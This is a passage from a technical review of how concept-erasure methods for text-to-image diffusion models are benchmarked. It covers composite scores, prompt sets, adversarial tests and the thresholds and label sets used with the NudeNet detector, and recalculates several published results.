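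$$H_o=\frac{3}{(1-\text{Acc}_e)^{-1}+(\text{Acc}_s)^{-1}+(1-\text{Acc}_g)^{-1}}$$

For celebrities they dropped the synonyms:

$$H_c=\frac{2}{(1-\text{Acc}_e)^{-1}+(\text{Acc}_s)^{-1}}$$

A harmonic mean stays close to the lowest of its inputs, which is useful in concept erasure because extreme failures are common. Before any editing, the detector used by Lu and colleagues recognised 96.48% of the celebrities they planned to erase and 93.88% of those they planned to keep. The unedited model would therefore score 48.7 out of 100 on an ordinary average of erasure (100 − 96.48 = 3.52) and retention (93.88), but only 6.8 on the harmonic mean of the two.

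The choice of mean can also reverse a ranking. In the test by Wu and colleagues described earlier, the detector recognised no celebrities after UCE, while after ESD it recognised 23.0% of the erased ones and 12.9% of the others. UCE scores higher on the ordinary average (50.0 to 45.0), but ESD scores higher on the harmonic mean (22.1 to 0).

A harmonic mean still cannot show what kind of failure lowered the score. Lu and colleagues tested stripped-down versions of MACE on 100 celebrities, and two versions with similar scores failed in opposite ways. One scored 46.72 because it left 67.79% of the erased celebrities recognisable, although 85.05% of the others also stayed recognisable. The other scored 48.66 because only 32.16% of the others stayed recognisable, although it erased nearly everyone it should have.

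For painters' styles, the paper uses a different formula under a similar symbol. $H_a$ is the CLIP Score on styles to keep minus the CLIP Score on erased styles. A model that produced noise for every prompt would score about the same on both, so its $H_a$ would be near zero, which is better than the unedited model's −0.73. UCE came second of seven methods on $H_a$, with 4.39 against 5.99 for MACE, although its FID on ordinary captions was 77.72, compared with 14.04 for the unedited model. $H_a$ does not reflect this damage because the formula leaves out ordinary captions.

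Later papers have adopted the harmonic mean. Sun and colleagues use a two-part version, and *ACE* (Attentional Concept Erasure, 2025) adopts MACE's benchmarks and a three-part composite. Even with a shared formula, scores from different papers are not interchangeable. *ACE* reports remaining accuracy on erased objects of 2.1% for MACE and 33% for ESD-x, while Lu and colleagues reported averages of 8.49% and 26.93%. *ACE* uses Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead of 1.4, which may explain some of the difference.

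### Whether a new metric favours its own method

Fuchi and Takagi worried that a metric can suit the method it is introduced with, and MACE shows this more clearly than ConceptBench or ICEB. Lu and colleagues designed MACE to remove traces of the target from the other words in a prompt and to block both the target's name and its synonyms. They also included synonyms in their composite score. The table shows their results for erasing "automobile", and its last row gives the harmonic mean recalculated without synonyms.

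| | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|
| Erased class still recognised (lower is better) | 4.73% | 6.97% |
| Synonyms still recognised (lower is better) | 37.25% | 14.22% |
| Other classes recognised (higher is better) | 99.02% | 95.18% |
| Harmonic mean, as published | 82.1 | 91.1 |
| Harmonic mean without synonyms | 97.1 | 94.1 |

On the automobile class, MACE beats UCE by nine points when the score includes synonyms but trails it by three when they are left out. This doesn't make the published score unfair, since someone erasing automobiles presumably wants the synonyms to stop working too, and testing only the name would have missed UCE's weakness. The researchers found a real problem and also chose a score that rewards their method for solving it. Averaged over all ten classes, MACE leads UCE either way, but leaving out the synonyms shrinks its lead from about six points to about two.

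A new metric does not always favour the method it was introduced with. When the SPM researchers erased Snoopy, ESD scored better on CER, with 77.62% against 20.12% for SPM. They published this result and based their case for SPM on retention. The FID between Mickey Mouse images generated before and after the edit was 28.39 for SPM and 129.07 for ESD, where lower means less change.

The larger problem is that older methods have no score on a new metric until someone reruns them. Zhang and colleagues published memorization scores only for FMN, so readers cannot use them to tell whether it forgets more than other methods. When Lu and colleagues ran FMN on their own test, CLIP still recognised the erased object in 96.96% of images, barely below the 98.63% for the unedited model. FMN might have scored better with different settings, because Lu and colleagues used the recommended ones and its developers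 warn that it can need manual tuning for each concept. Comparisons based on reruns therefore depend on how well the testers run other people's methods.

### The four parts of EraseEval

Fuchi and Takagi avoided one source of bias in EraseEval by leaving their own earlier erasure method out of the comparison. Their composite score has four parts, each between 0 and 1, where higher is better. In the formulas, $f$ is the base model, $f_C$ is the edited model and $p$ is a prompt.

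$M_1$ uses prompts that name the target. A vision-language model writes captions for the pictures from before and after the erasure, and a text encoder $\text{TE}$ measures how similar the captions are:

$$M_1=\lambda\cos\big(\text{TE}(\text{caption of }f(p)),\ \text{TE}(\text{caption of }f_C(p))\big)$$

The factor $\lambda$ is 0 if both the captioning model and a separate detector find the target in the new picture, and 1 otherwise. $M_2$ uses implicit prompts that made the base model produce the target, and compares the pictures directly through an image encoder $\text{IE}$:

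$$M_2=\lambda\cos\big(\text{IE}(f(p)),\ \text{IE}(f_C(p))\big)$$

$M_3$ and $M_4$ measure retention on COCO captions. In simplified form, with $\text{CS}$ for the CLIP Score, they are

$$M_3=\min\!\Big(\frac{\text{CS}(f_C)}{\text{CS}(f)},\,1\Big),\qquad M_4=\max\!\Big(0,\ \min\!\Big(2-\frac{\text{CMMD}(f_C)}{\text{CMMD}(f)},\,1\Big)\Big)$$

Both parts are capped at 1, so a method gains nothing by improving on the base model. $M_3$ reaches zero only if the CLIP Score falls to zero, while $M_4$ reaches zero as soon as CMMD doubles from the base model's 0.521. Every edited model with a CMMD above about 1.04 therefore gets zero on $M_4$, whether its images are poor or pure noise.

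The composite is the geometric mean:

$$M=\sqrt[4]{M_1\cdot M_2\cdot M_3\cdot M_4}$$

Fuchi and Takagi chose this mean so that a low score on any part would pull down the whole. They suggest that researchers can add more parts later, but a composite with five parts would not be comparable with published scores that have four.

### SDD and the painters' styles

SDD's results on painters' styles show how much a composite score depends on the rule for combining its parts. SDD, which leaves the model unable to draw most things, has the best $M_2$ of the 11 methods, 0.578. It scores 0.941 on $M_1$, 0.335 on $M_3$ and 0 on $M_4$, so its composite is 0.

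The table shows the published composite score for SDD and four other methods, followed by three recalculations from the same data. Ranks are out of all 11 methods.

| Method | Published geometric mean | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of $M_1$ and $M_2$ only | Geometric mean for each painter, then averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receler | 0.79 (1st) | 0.84 (1st) | 0.63 (2nd) | 0.74 (1st) |
| UCE | 0.75 (2nd) | 0.82 (2nd) | 0.57 (3rd) | 0.66 (2nd) |
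| SalUn | 0.69 (5th) | 0.80 (5th) | 0.48 (6th) | 0.24 (7th) |
| FMN | 0.65 (8th) | 0.79 (6th) | 0.43 (10th) | 0.34 (6th) |
| SDD | 0 (11th) | 0.46 (11th) | 0.74 (1st) | 0 (11th) |

Under the published rule, a method has to do reasonably well on all four parts to get a good score. The composite is very sensitive when one part is near zero. If SDD's $M_4$ were 0.01 instead of 0, its composite would rise to 0.21, even though the pictures would be hardly any better. The rule also gives 0 to a model that has erased nothing, because $\lambda$ would be 0 whenever the target appeared. A reader who sees only the composite cannot tell such a model from SDD, which erases a lot but ruins the rest.

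With an arithmetic mean, good retention can make up for poor erasure. A model that had erased nothing would score 1 on $M_3$ and $M_4$ and 0 on the other parts, for an average of 0.50, which is higher than SDD's 0.46. Most methods barely affect ordinary pictures, so they get almost half of the available points from retention, and their scores end up close together.

SDD moves from last place to first when the score uses only $M_1$ and $M_2$, because nothing in the score then measures the damage to unrelated pictures. SDD gets 0.941 on $M_1$, against 0.928 to 0.977 for the other methods, even though captions of ruined pictures should differ from captions of good ones. The captions' embeddings seem to be similar almost regardless of what the pictures show, so $M_1$ mostly measures whether the detector found the target.

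The last column changes only the order of averaging and combining. Fuchi and Takagi averaged each part over the four painters and then combined the averages. Like ESD, SalUn scored 0 on $M_2$ for every painter except Greg Rutkowski, for whom it scored 0.922, so its average $M_2$ was 0.231, which doesn't show the three zeros. Combining the parts for each painter first gives SalUn three composite scores of zero and lowers its final score from 0.69 to 0.24, below FMN's.

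The composite also contains less information than its four parts suggest. For painters' styles, the methods apart from SDD rank in almost the same order on the composite as on $M_2$ alone, which measures results on implicit prompts. The only other exception is SPM, which ranks two places lower on the composite because its $M_4$ is 0.818.

### When one number is enough

If one method is better than another on every measure, any reasonable composite will rank it higher. Full MACE left 4.31% of the erased celebrities recognisable and kept 84.56% of the others recognisable, while a version without its special choice of training steps left 18.70% and kept 61.78%. A single number is a convenient summary here, and full MACE ranks higher whether that number is a harmonic or an arithmetic mean.

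A composite is also useful for tuning a method, when one team fixes everything else and wants to avoid bad settings, such as training for too long. Lu and colleagues trained a variant of MACE for different numbers of steps. $H_c$ fell from 83.73 after five steps to 55.63 after 50, by which point the model had lost most of the celebrities it was meant to keep.

In the same experiment, $H_c$ stayed between 83.26 and 83.73 from one step to ten, while the share of erased celebrities still recognised fell from 15.39% to 10.47% and the share of other celebrities recognised fell from 82.37% to 77.81%. The composite is of little use for choosing among these settings because the choice depends on the user's priorities. A company facing a legal complaint might prefer ten steps, and one that mainly wants to protect the model's other abilities might prefer one. $H_c$ is slightly higher at five steps,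 but only because its formula gives erasure and retention equal weight.

When methods trade erasure against retention in this way, a paper needs to report the separate measures, because readers can't recover them from a composite. It also needs to give the unedited model's scores and the order in which it averaged and combined the measures. Readers can then calculate whichever composite suits their purpose. Wu and colleagues adapted their tests partly from MACE's but reported erasure and retention separately, without a composite, which made it possible to compare two kinds of mean on their results above.

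## The concepts and prompts chosen for the test

All the measures described so far, single or composite, depend on which pictures are scored. Those pictures depend on the target concepts researchers pick and the prompts they write, and either choice can change which method scores best.

### Easy targets and hard ones

Fuchi and Takagi used each of eleven methods to erase six kinds of object, one at a time. Cat, dog and frog come from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Tench (a freshwater fish), gas pump and golf ball come from Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily classified classes. The table gives $M_1$, the part of EraseEval that uses prompts naming the target, for five of the methods.

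| Target | ESD | SalUn | UCE | SPM | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Dog | 0 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Frog | 0 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Tench | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gas pump | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Golf ball | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

ESD scores 0 on every animal and about 0.97 on every Imagenette class. A score of 0 means the target still appeared in every picture. The animal scores mostly move in steps of about 0.097, which suggests ten pictures per target, so UCE's 0.19 on dogs probably means it removed the dog from two of the ten pictures.

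An easy set like Imagenette can't separate the methods, because all eleven do well on it, scoring between 0.936 and 0.972 on the three classes used. The target has apparently gone from every picture, so the scores differ only by small variations in caption similarity, which give a misleading ranking. SalUn, CA and ESD have the highest average scores on the three Imagenette classes but the lowest on the three animals, where Receler and SDD, the bottom two on Imagenette, take the top two places. One likely reason is that a method that changes pictures only slightly keeps the captions similar when the target is easy to remove, but fails to remove a hard target.

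ESD's published average for objects, 0.485, depends almost entirely on the mix of classes. It would have been 0.97 with only the Imagenette classes and 0 with only the animals. The difficulty of a class also varies with the method. UCE and SPM do equally well on cats, but SPM does better on dogs and UCE does better on frogs.

The same target can be hard to erase in one study and fairly easy in another. In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) also used ESD to erase cats, dogs and frogs from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their detector still found the cat in 31.3% of pictures, the dog in 22.7% and the frog in 19.3%, so ESD mostly worked on targets where Fuchi and Takagi saw it fail every time. Weng and colleagues used five short prompts, such as "A photo of" followed by the name, while Fuchi and Takagi generated theirs with a language model. The two groups also used different detectors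 and made their own ESD models. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and the published numbers don't show which.

In tests by Weng and colleagues, "automobile" was the hardest of the ten CIFAR-10 classes to erase. It remained in 59.3% of pictures after ESD, 44.0% after UCE and 50.7% after Receler, compared with 10.0%, 3.3% and 2.7% for "bird". Weng and colleagues suggest that cars are hard to suppress because they look so varied. The unedited model drew each class at least 92% of the time, so its original ability to draw them does not explain the difference.

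Fuchi and Takagi recommend testing on harder concepts, such as the CIFAR-10 classes. Moon and colleagues instead left objects out of HUB, their Holistic Unlearning Benchmark, because few people would realistically want to remove something as general as a car. That makes their results more relevant to likely uses. But Fuchi and Takagi found that proper nouns were mostly easy to erase, with every method scoring between 0.93 and 0.97 on $M_1$ for every celebrity. A benchmark without common objects therefore needs more demanding prompts to distinguish the methods.

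### One prompt or ten thousand

Moon and colleagues counted how many prompts per concept earlier papers had used, excluding nudity and other unsafe content, for which these papers used the I2P collection. The ESD and UCE papers used one, MACE five, CA ten, and SA and Receler 50 each. Their own benchmark, HUB, has 16,000 prompts per concept. About 10,000 are English prompts for the main test, 5,000 are translations of 1,000 of those into five languages, and 1,000 are adversarial.

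Generating more pictures from one prompt does not make up for a lack of prompts. If a tester picks $p$ prompts at random and makes $m$ pictures from each, the variance of the measured rate is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{p}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{pm}$$

where the first term comes from differences between prompts and the second from differences between pictures made from the same prompt. Increasing $m$ shrinks only the second term. Suppose an edited model always draws the target for half of the prompts that people might type, and never for the other half. A tester with one prompt will measure either 0% or 100%, even with 500 pictures. With ten prompts the typical error is about 16 percentage points, and with 10,000 it is half a point.

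This calculation makes HUB look somewhat better than it is, because its prompts are not a random sample of what people type. A language model listed attributes that go with each concept, then wrote prompts that combined up to three of them. Ten thousand prompts written by one model will share some patterns, though they are still much more varied than prompts made from a single template.

The usual prompt template is "a photo of" followed by the target's name. Moon and colleagues point out that real users often write long, detailed prompts to get better pictures, and that they can refer to the same thing by a synonym. The template doesn't test either case, or prompts in other languages, or descriptions that never mention the name. Methods like ESD train on the target's name, so a test that uses only the name gives the edited model nearly the same input as in training.

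### Prompts that leave out the name

EMMA, the benchmark by Wei and colleagues, separates these possibilities. It has two kinds of explicit prompt and three kinds of implicit prompt:

- **Name:** the target's ordinary name, such as "cat"
- **Prefix:** the name joined to another word, such as "cutecat"
- **Variant:** a synonym or nickname, such as "kitten"
- **Short description:** one sentence that describes the target without naming it
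- **Long description:** a more detailed version of the short one

ChatGPT wrote the variants and descriptions. The short description of a dog, for example, mentions a loyal, energetic companion with a wagging tail. To check that the descriptions made sense, Wei and colleagues asked four native English speakers to match 94 of them to concepts, choosing from five options each time. The participants chose correctly for 91% of the short descriptions and 93% of the long ones, and made no mistakes on objects. The descriptions clearly fit their concepts, but choosing from five options is easier than guessing unaided, so a description alone may not bring its concept to mind as readily.

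Wei and colleagues erased each of 79 everyday objects and generated 30 pictures per prompt. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which the classifier did not find the erased object, so higher is better.

| Prompts | Unedited model | CA | ESD | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 5.7 | 16.5 | 89.7 | 82.6 | 98.6 |
| Prefix | 23.9 | 26.9 | 91.0 | 86.8 | 97.8 |
| Variant | 40.9 | 40.6 | 82.1 | 80.1 | 90.5 |
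| Short description | 29.3 | 25.7 | 67.6 | 78.0 | 76.4 |
| Long description | 23.2 | 21.2 | 61.7 | 73.8 | 70.5 |

MACE is the best method on names and also leads on variants, as its focus on synonyms would suggest. UCE does slightly better than MACE on long descriptions, which contain neither the name nor a synonym. MACE and ESD each lose 28 points between names and long descriptions, while UCE loses only nine.

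### How the prompts reverse a ranking

These differences are large enough to change the winner on a composite score. The next table combines each erasure score with a retention score, using the harmonic mean from the MACE paper. The retention score is the percentage of pictures in which the model correctly drew concepts that resemble the target, which was 79.4 for MACE and 86.0 for UCE. Wei and colleagues do not publish these composites, which are a calculation from EMMA's main table of results. For MACE on named prompts, the calculation is

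$$\frac{2\times 98.6\times 79.4}{98.6+79.4}=88.0$$

| Prompts used to test erasure | MACE | UCE | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 88.0 | 84.3 | MACE |
| Prefix | 87.6 | 86.4 | MACE |
| Variant | 84.6 | 82.9 | MACE |
| Short description | 77.9 | 81.8 | UCE |
| Long description | 74.7 | 79.4 | UCE |

Every row uses the same edited models, classifier, retention scores and formula. MACE would beat UCE by almost four points in a study that tested only names, but trail it by almost five in one that tested only long descriptions. If the two kinds of prompt had equal weight, the methods would tie at 81.9.

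Both rankings are valid. A company that wants to stop ordinary requests for a named product would care most about the first row, while one that expects people to work around the name would care more about the last. A paper is misleading when it reports one of these rows as the method's general ability to erase concepts.

### What the base model could draw in the first place

A model can fail to draw a concept even when nothing has been erased, as with "cassette player" in the ESD tests. When Wei and colleagues gave unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 short descriptions of celebrities, it scored 96.0 for "erasing" them, because it can rarely draw the right person from a description. MACE's high score of 97.9 on the same prompts is only 1.9 points above the unedited model's.

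To correct for this, a tester can run the unedited model on the same prompts. If the target appears in a share $b$ of its pictures and in a share $e$ of the edited model's pictures, then

$$\text{corrected erasure}=1-\frac{e}{b}$$

The corrected score is the fraction of the original appearances that the edit removed. It is 100% if the target never appears after the edit, zero if the edit made no difference, and negative if the target appears more often than before. With long descriptions of objects, the target appears in 76.8% of the unedited model's pictures and 29.5% of MACE's, so the corrected score is $1-29.5/76.8=61.6\%$, compared with an uncorrected 70.5%.

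The correction matters most for weak methods. CA's uncorrected scores for objects are 16.5 on names and 40.6 on variants, which makes it look better at blocking synonyms than names. After correction they are 11.5% and −0.5%. CA removed a few of the named objects and had no effect on the variants, which even the unedited model often failed to draw.

For celebrities on short descriptions, the correction turns MACE's 97.9 into 47.5% and UCE's 99.7 into 92.5%. These figures are fragile because they depend on the 4% of pictures in which the unedited model drew the right person. When $b$ is this small, it is better to say that the prompts can't test erasure. The edited and unedited models also need to run with the same settings. CA's corrected score on these prompts is about −130%, but Wei and colleagues ran CA with more denoising steps than the other methods, which may have made its faces easier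 to recognise.

On a single set of prompts and one base model, the correction never changes the order of the methods, because it rescales all their scores in the same way. It does change comparisons between prompt sets or base models, and it can change composite scores. With corrected erasure scores, MACE still leads UCE on names, by 87.9 to 83.7, and UCE still leads MACE on long descriptions, by 74.6 to 69.4. These corrections use averages over many targets because EMMA's main table contains those averages. Correcting each target separately and then averaging could give somewhat different figures.

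Fuchi and Takagi dealt with the same problem by filtering their implicit prompts for ones that made the unedited model draw the target. This stops a method from getting credit for the base model's failures, although a new base model would need a new set of prompts. They also had to write the prompts for tench, Greg Rutkowski, Pikachu and Homer Simpson by hand. That casts some doubt on the gap described earlier between ESD's score for Rutkowski and its zeros for the other painters. Rutkowski's style may be easier to erase, or the handwritten prompts may have been weaker.

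### Inputs other than ordinary prompts

People also use image generators without typing an ordinary description. Some use textual inversion to add a vector learned from reference pictures. Others edit an existing picture by converting it into starting noise and generating a new one from that noise. Weng and colleagues tested three methods with both kinds of input. The table shows the percentage of pictures that still contained the target, so lower is better. In the rows for learned vectors and noise, the tester had no access to the edited model's weights.

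| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts with the name | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Adversarial prompts | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Learned vector | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Noise from a picture, no text | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Noise from a picture, with the word "object" | 53.1 | 36.9 | 54.4 |
| Noise from a picture, with the target's name | 39.5 | 34.7 | 28.0 |

Each of the three methods is best in at least one row. Receler, which trains against adversarial prompts, does well whenever the input includes the target's name or something close to it. ESD is the worst of the three on short prompts but the best on noise without text. For all three methods, the target is less likely to appear when the prompt names it than when there is no text, probably because these edits respond to the name.

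When the tester had access to the edited weights, learned vectors brought the target back in over 90% of pictures for ESD and UCE, and in 56.0% for Receler. Weng and colleagues conclude that current methods break the link between words and pictures without fully removing the concept. The results for learned vectors support this fairly well, but the results for noise are harder to interpret. Noise made from a picture of an airplane already contains information about that airplane, so a model might rebuild much of the picture even if the concept of an airplane had been removed. Weng and colleagues give the unedited model's rate for ordinary and adversarial prompts (96.1% and 95.0%) but not for noise, so readers cannot apply the correction above.

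### Tests that change as they go

Researchers can also let software search for a model's weaknesses. Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents*, built a system in which several language models propose tests, run them on an edited model and use the results to plan the next round. They compared it with five other ways of producing tests. They ran all six on the same ten ESD models, each with one concept erased, and generated 100 pictures per model with each method.

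The measured failure rate depended heavily on where the tests came from. For the model with nudity erased, it ranged from 7% to 84%, and for Van Gogh from 0% to 90%. Tests that a language model wrote without any feedback found failures in 12.6% of pictures on average, compared with 51.1% for the agents. The agents found dogs in only 60% of pictures, though, while two of the other approaches found them in 90%. The paper reports an average of 45.9% for the runner-up, but that approach's ten scores average 48.9%, which cuts the agents' lead from about five points to two.

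Attack success rates also depend on the prompt set, and they can differ even between studies that take their prompts from the same source. Weng and colleagues and Xue and colleagues both tested ESD with adversarial prompts from Ring-A-Bell. Weng and colleagues still found birds in 69.3% of pictures and dogs in 79.3%, while Xue and colleagues found them in 92% and 90%. The studies may also have used different ESD edit strengths and detectors, so the prompts may not explain the whole gap.

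Adaptive tests can make erasure methods hard to compare because each edited model faces different tests. Xue and colleagues ran their agents against several methods and reported the share of test ideas that made the target appear in at least one of ten pictures. A model that produced the target in exactly one picture for every idea would score 100% on this measure, but 10% on a count of pictures. MACE did best, failing on 34% of ideas, compared with 57% for UCE and 68% for SPM.

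Part of MACE's advantage may come from tests that never ran. The agents write their own code, which ran for only 73% of the ideas they tried on MACE, compared with 100% for UCE. The paper's formula counts an idea whose code didn't run as one that revealed no failure. Among ideas whose code did run, roughly 47% revealed a failure in MACE and 57% in UCE, which shrinks the gap from 23 points to about ten.

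A tester could combine the two approaches by letting agents search for revealing prompts, then running the same fixed set on every method. The search would have to cover all the methods, since prompts found by attacking ESD alone would tend to make ESD look worse than the others.

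## The detectors that decide whether a concept is still there

After an edited model generates images, a detector checks each one for the erased concept. Differences in detectors may partly explain why two studies described earlier disagreed so sharply about how well ESD erases cats. Nudity is the clearest example of the problem because many papers use the same detector for it but set it up differently.

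### How NudeNet works and how papers set it

The usual detector for nudity is NudeNet, an open-source program from 2019 that looks for body parts. For each part it finds, it gives a class, such as "belly" or "female breast", and a confidence between 0 and 1. One picture can contain several detections. To get a score from them, a tester chooses a threshold $\tau$ and a label set $L$, the classes that count as nudity. Picture $i$ is then positive if at least one detection $j$, with class $k_{ij}$ and confidence $s_{ij}$, meets both conditions:

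$$\text{flag}_i=\mathbb{1}\big(\text{some } j \text{ has } k_{ij}\in L \text{ and } s_{ij}\ge\tau\big)$$

Some papers report the share of pictures that the detector flags, and others report the total number of detections. *ScaleErasure* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports both. After erasure with the paper's own method, NudeNet made 182 detections in pictures generated from the 931 sexual prompts in I2P, and 9.99% of the pictures counted as failures. That is 93 pictures, with about two detections each if both figures count the same NudeNet classes.

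Changing the detector's confidence threshold can reverse a ranking. Suppose one edited model leaves vague, skin-coloured shapes in 20 of 100 pictures, each detected as nudity with a confidence of 0.5, and another leaves clear nudity in 10 of 100, each detected with a confidence of 0.9. At a threshold of 0.45, the first model looks worse, with a score of 20% against 10%. At 0.6, the first model scores 0% and the second still scores 10%.

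*Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (Jain, Shibuya and colleagues, 2024) uses both of these thresholds. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.45 when NudeNet is used alone and 0.7 when it is one part of a stricter test.

| Study | Test | Threshold | What the study counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | main nudity test | 0.6 | detections in nine classes, including armpits, belly and feet |
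| Wang and colleagues | tests under attack | 0.6 | detections in four classes: female and male breasts and genitalia |
| Jain and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.45 | share of prompts that lead to nudity |
| Jain and colleagues | I2P on FLUX.1-dev, a newer model | 0.6 | detections grouped as "common", "female" and "male" |
| Xiang and colleagues | NudeNet alone | 0.45 | share of cases that lead to nudity |
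| Xiang and colleagues | combined test | 0.7, as one of several conditions | share of cases with recognisable explicit anatomy |

Jain and colleagues switched to a detector threshold of 0.6 for FLUX.1-dev to follow the protocol of EraseAnything, an earlier erasure method also in their comparison. They acknowledge that absolute success rates can depend on the detector and threshold, and say they keep both fixed across methods for this reason. Readers can therefore compare methods within each table, but not the Stable Diffusion results with the FLUX results. Researchers who want to match two earlier protocols may have no better option, unless they run the detector at both thresholds and report both results.

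### Counting armpits

The choice of which labels to count can affect the result as much as the threshold. Wang and colleagues publish the number of detections in each of their nine classes, so anyone can recalculate the total with a different set of labels. They tested Infinity-2B, which generates images at increasing resolutions instead of removing noise, and adapted the older erasure methods to it.

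The next table compares their published totals with a recount of four explicit classes: female breasts, female genitalia, male genitalia and anus. The recount leaves out armpits, belly, feet, buttocks and male breasts. SLD appears at two strengths.

| Model | All nine classes | Change from base model | Four explicit classes | Change from base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1,042 | | 286 | |
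| ScaleErasure | 182 | −83% | 36 | −87% |
| ESD-u | 296 | −72% | 79 | −72% |
| ESD-x | 466 | −55% | 130 | −55% |
| SLD-strong | 474 | −55% | 140 | −51% |
| RECE | 549 | −47% | 264 | −8% |
| UCE | 646 | −38% | 326 | +14% |
| SLD-medium | 744 | −29% | 186 | −35% |

The two counts use the same pictures, detector and threshold, but one includes nine classes and the other four. UCE removes 38% of the detections in the nine-class count but does worse than the unedited model in the four-class count. SLD-medium ranks last among the edited models with nine classes and fifth with four, ahead of RECE and UCE.

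The reversal happens because armpits, bellies and feet make up 711 of the base model's 1,042 detections, or 68%. UCE reduced armpit detections from 485 to 104, which accounts for almost all of its apparent success. On the same prompts, detections of female breasts rose from 283 to 303, and those of female and male genitalia together rose from 3 to 22. SLD-medium left more armpit detections than UCE (346) but fewer detections of female breasts (180).

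The result holds for two other choices of explicit classes. If buttocks also count, UCE has 345 detections and the base model 303. With the four classes that Wang and colleagues use in their own attack tests, UCE has 338 and the base model 314. SLD-medium stays ahead of RECE and UCE in both cases.

A user study in the same paper weakly supports the recount. Ten people rated how well each method had removed the unwanted content, and SLD-medium received 734 points out of 1,000, compared with 668 for RECE and 646 for UCE. But the pictures also covered characters, painters' styles and violence, and the raters preferred SLD-medium to ESD-u, while no nudity count ranks SLD-medium higher.

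Neither label set is right for every purpose. A children's service might want to avoid bare midriffs, while most other users would not consider a sleeveless dress nudity. The nine-class count includes armpits, so a method can also score better by removing people from the picture altogether. Studies of whether a model still produces explicit images should report the explicit classes separately. These results apply only to the methods as adapted for Infinity-2B, so they don't show that UCE increases nudity in Stable Diffusion.

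The choice of classes doesn't always change the ranking this much. Jain and colleagues give counts for ten models based on FLUX.1-dev, including the unedited one. Excluding "common" body parts, which presumably include armpits and feet, swaps only two adjacent models in the ranking. One of them is ESD, whose reduction in detections shrinks from 16% to 11%. Label sets matter most when methods remove different kinds of detections, as UCE and SLD-medium did.

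### Readings of the same unedited model

Results from an unedited model show how much the judging matters. MMA-Diffusion has 1,000 adversarial prompts meant to produce nudity. Three studies ran these prompts on unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 and on versions edited with ESD, RECE and UCE. One of them, *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026), used a vision-language model as the judge. The table shows the percentage of pictures that each study counted as nudity.

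| Judge | Unedited model | ESD | RECE | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet at 0.45 (Jain and colleagues) | 95.7 | 12.7 | 13.3 | 17.7 |
| NudeNet at 0.45 (Xiang and colleagues) | 70.9 | 13.1 | 22.8 | 32.6 |
| Combined test (Xiang and colleagues) | 34.8 | 0.7 | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| Vision-language model, full violations only (Kil and colleagues) | 63.8 | 23.9 | 16.4 | 65.1 |

The readings for the unedited model range from 34.8% to 95.7%. Sun and colleagues, in the study described earlier, got 63% for sexual content on prompts from the same set. Erasure methods can't explain these differences, because none had been applied.

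Even the two groups that used NudeNet at a threshold of 0.45 reported scores 25 points apart, so naming the detector and its threshold isn't enough to make two scores comparable. The groups may have used different label sets, releases of NudeNet, random seeds or image settings.

The ranking of the edited models also changes. ESD has the lowest rate with NudeNet and the combined test, while RECE has the lowest with the vision-language judge. UCE ranks last every time, but its result ranges from much better than the base model to slightly worse. Differences in how each group obtained or ran the editing methods may also contribute to these changes.

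### Pictures that fool NudeNet

Xiang and colleagues noticed that NudeNet often flagged pictures with nothing explicit in them, including pictures of men's bare torsos, clothed people, suits of armour, puppets and blurred patches that look like censorship. They wanted to count a picture only if a person could recognise explicit anatomy in it, so they built a test from three signals. Two came from asking LlavaGuard, a vision-language model for safety checks, whether such anatomy was visible and whether the whole picture was a nude composition. The third was NudeNet's highest confidence for the explicit classes.

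A picture counts as positive only if LlavaGuard gives a sufficiently strong "yes" to both questions. In addition, either its "yes" to the anatomy question must be very strong or NudeNet's confidence must reach 0.7. The system receives no information about which model made the picture.

The researchers then attacked their edited model with UnlearnDiffAtk, which optimises prompts to bring nudity back. NudeNet alone flagged 36 of 118 cases (30.5%), and the combined test flagged none. The table shows how the choice of test changes the comparison with other methods that train or select weights to resist recovery of the concept. Lower numbers are better.

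| Method | NudeNet alone | Combined test |
|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 13.4% | 0.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 23.2% | 0.7% |
| STEREO | 25.4% | 0.0% |
| VisualErase | 30.5% | 0.0% |

VisualErase ranks fourth of nine edited models under this attack when NudeNet is the only detector, but ties for first under the combined test. The percentages also suggest that the methods were not all tested on the same number of cases. VisualErase's percentage matches 36 out of 118, while those for SalUn and AdvUnlearn are consistent with a total of 142 cases but not 118.

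The new test is stricter for a sensible reason, but it also helps Xiang and colleagues' method, much as counting synonyms helped MACE. They report that their edited model sometimes covers a body with a blur. Their rule counts strong blur as successful suppression, whereas NudeNet often treats it as nudity. Readers can see the effect of changing the test only because the paper includes both sets of results.

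The evidence for the test's accuracy is also weak. The researchers checked it on 83 labelled pictures, and it found 15 of the 19 that contained explicit anatomy and raised no false alarms on the other 64. But they chose the cut-offs on those same pictures, which tends to make a test look more accurate than it is. With only 19 positives, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 91%.

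### From the true rate to the reported one

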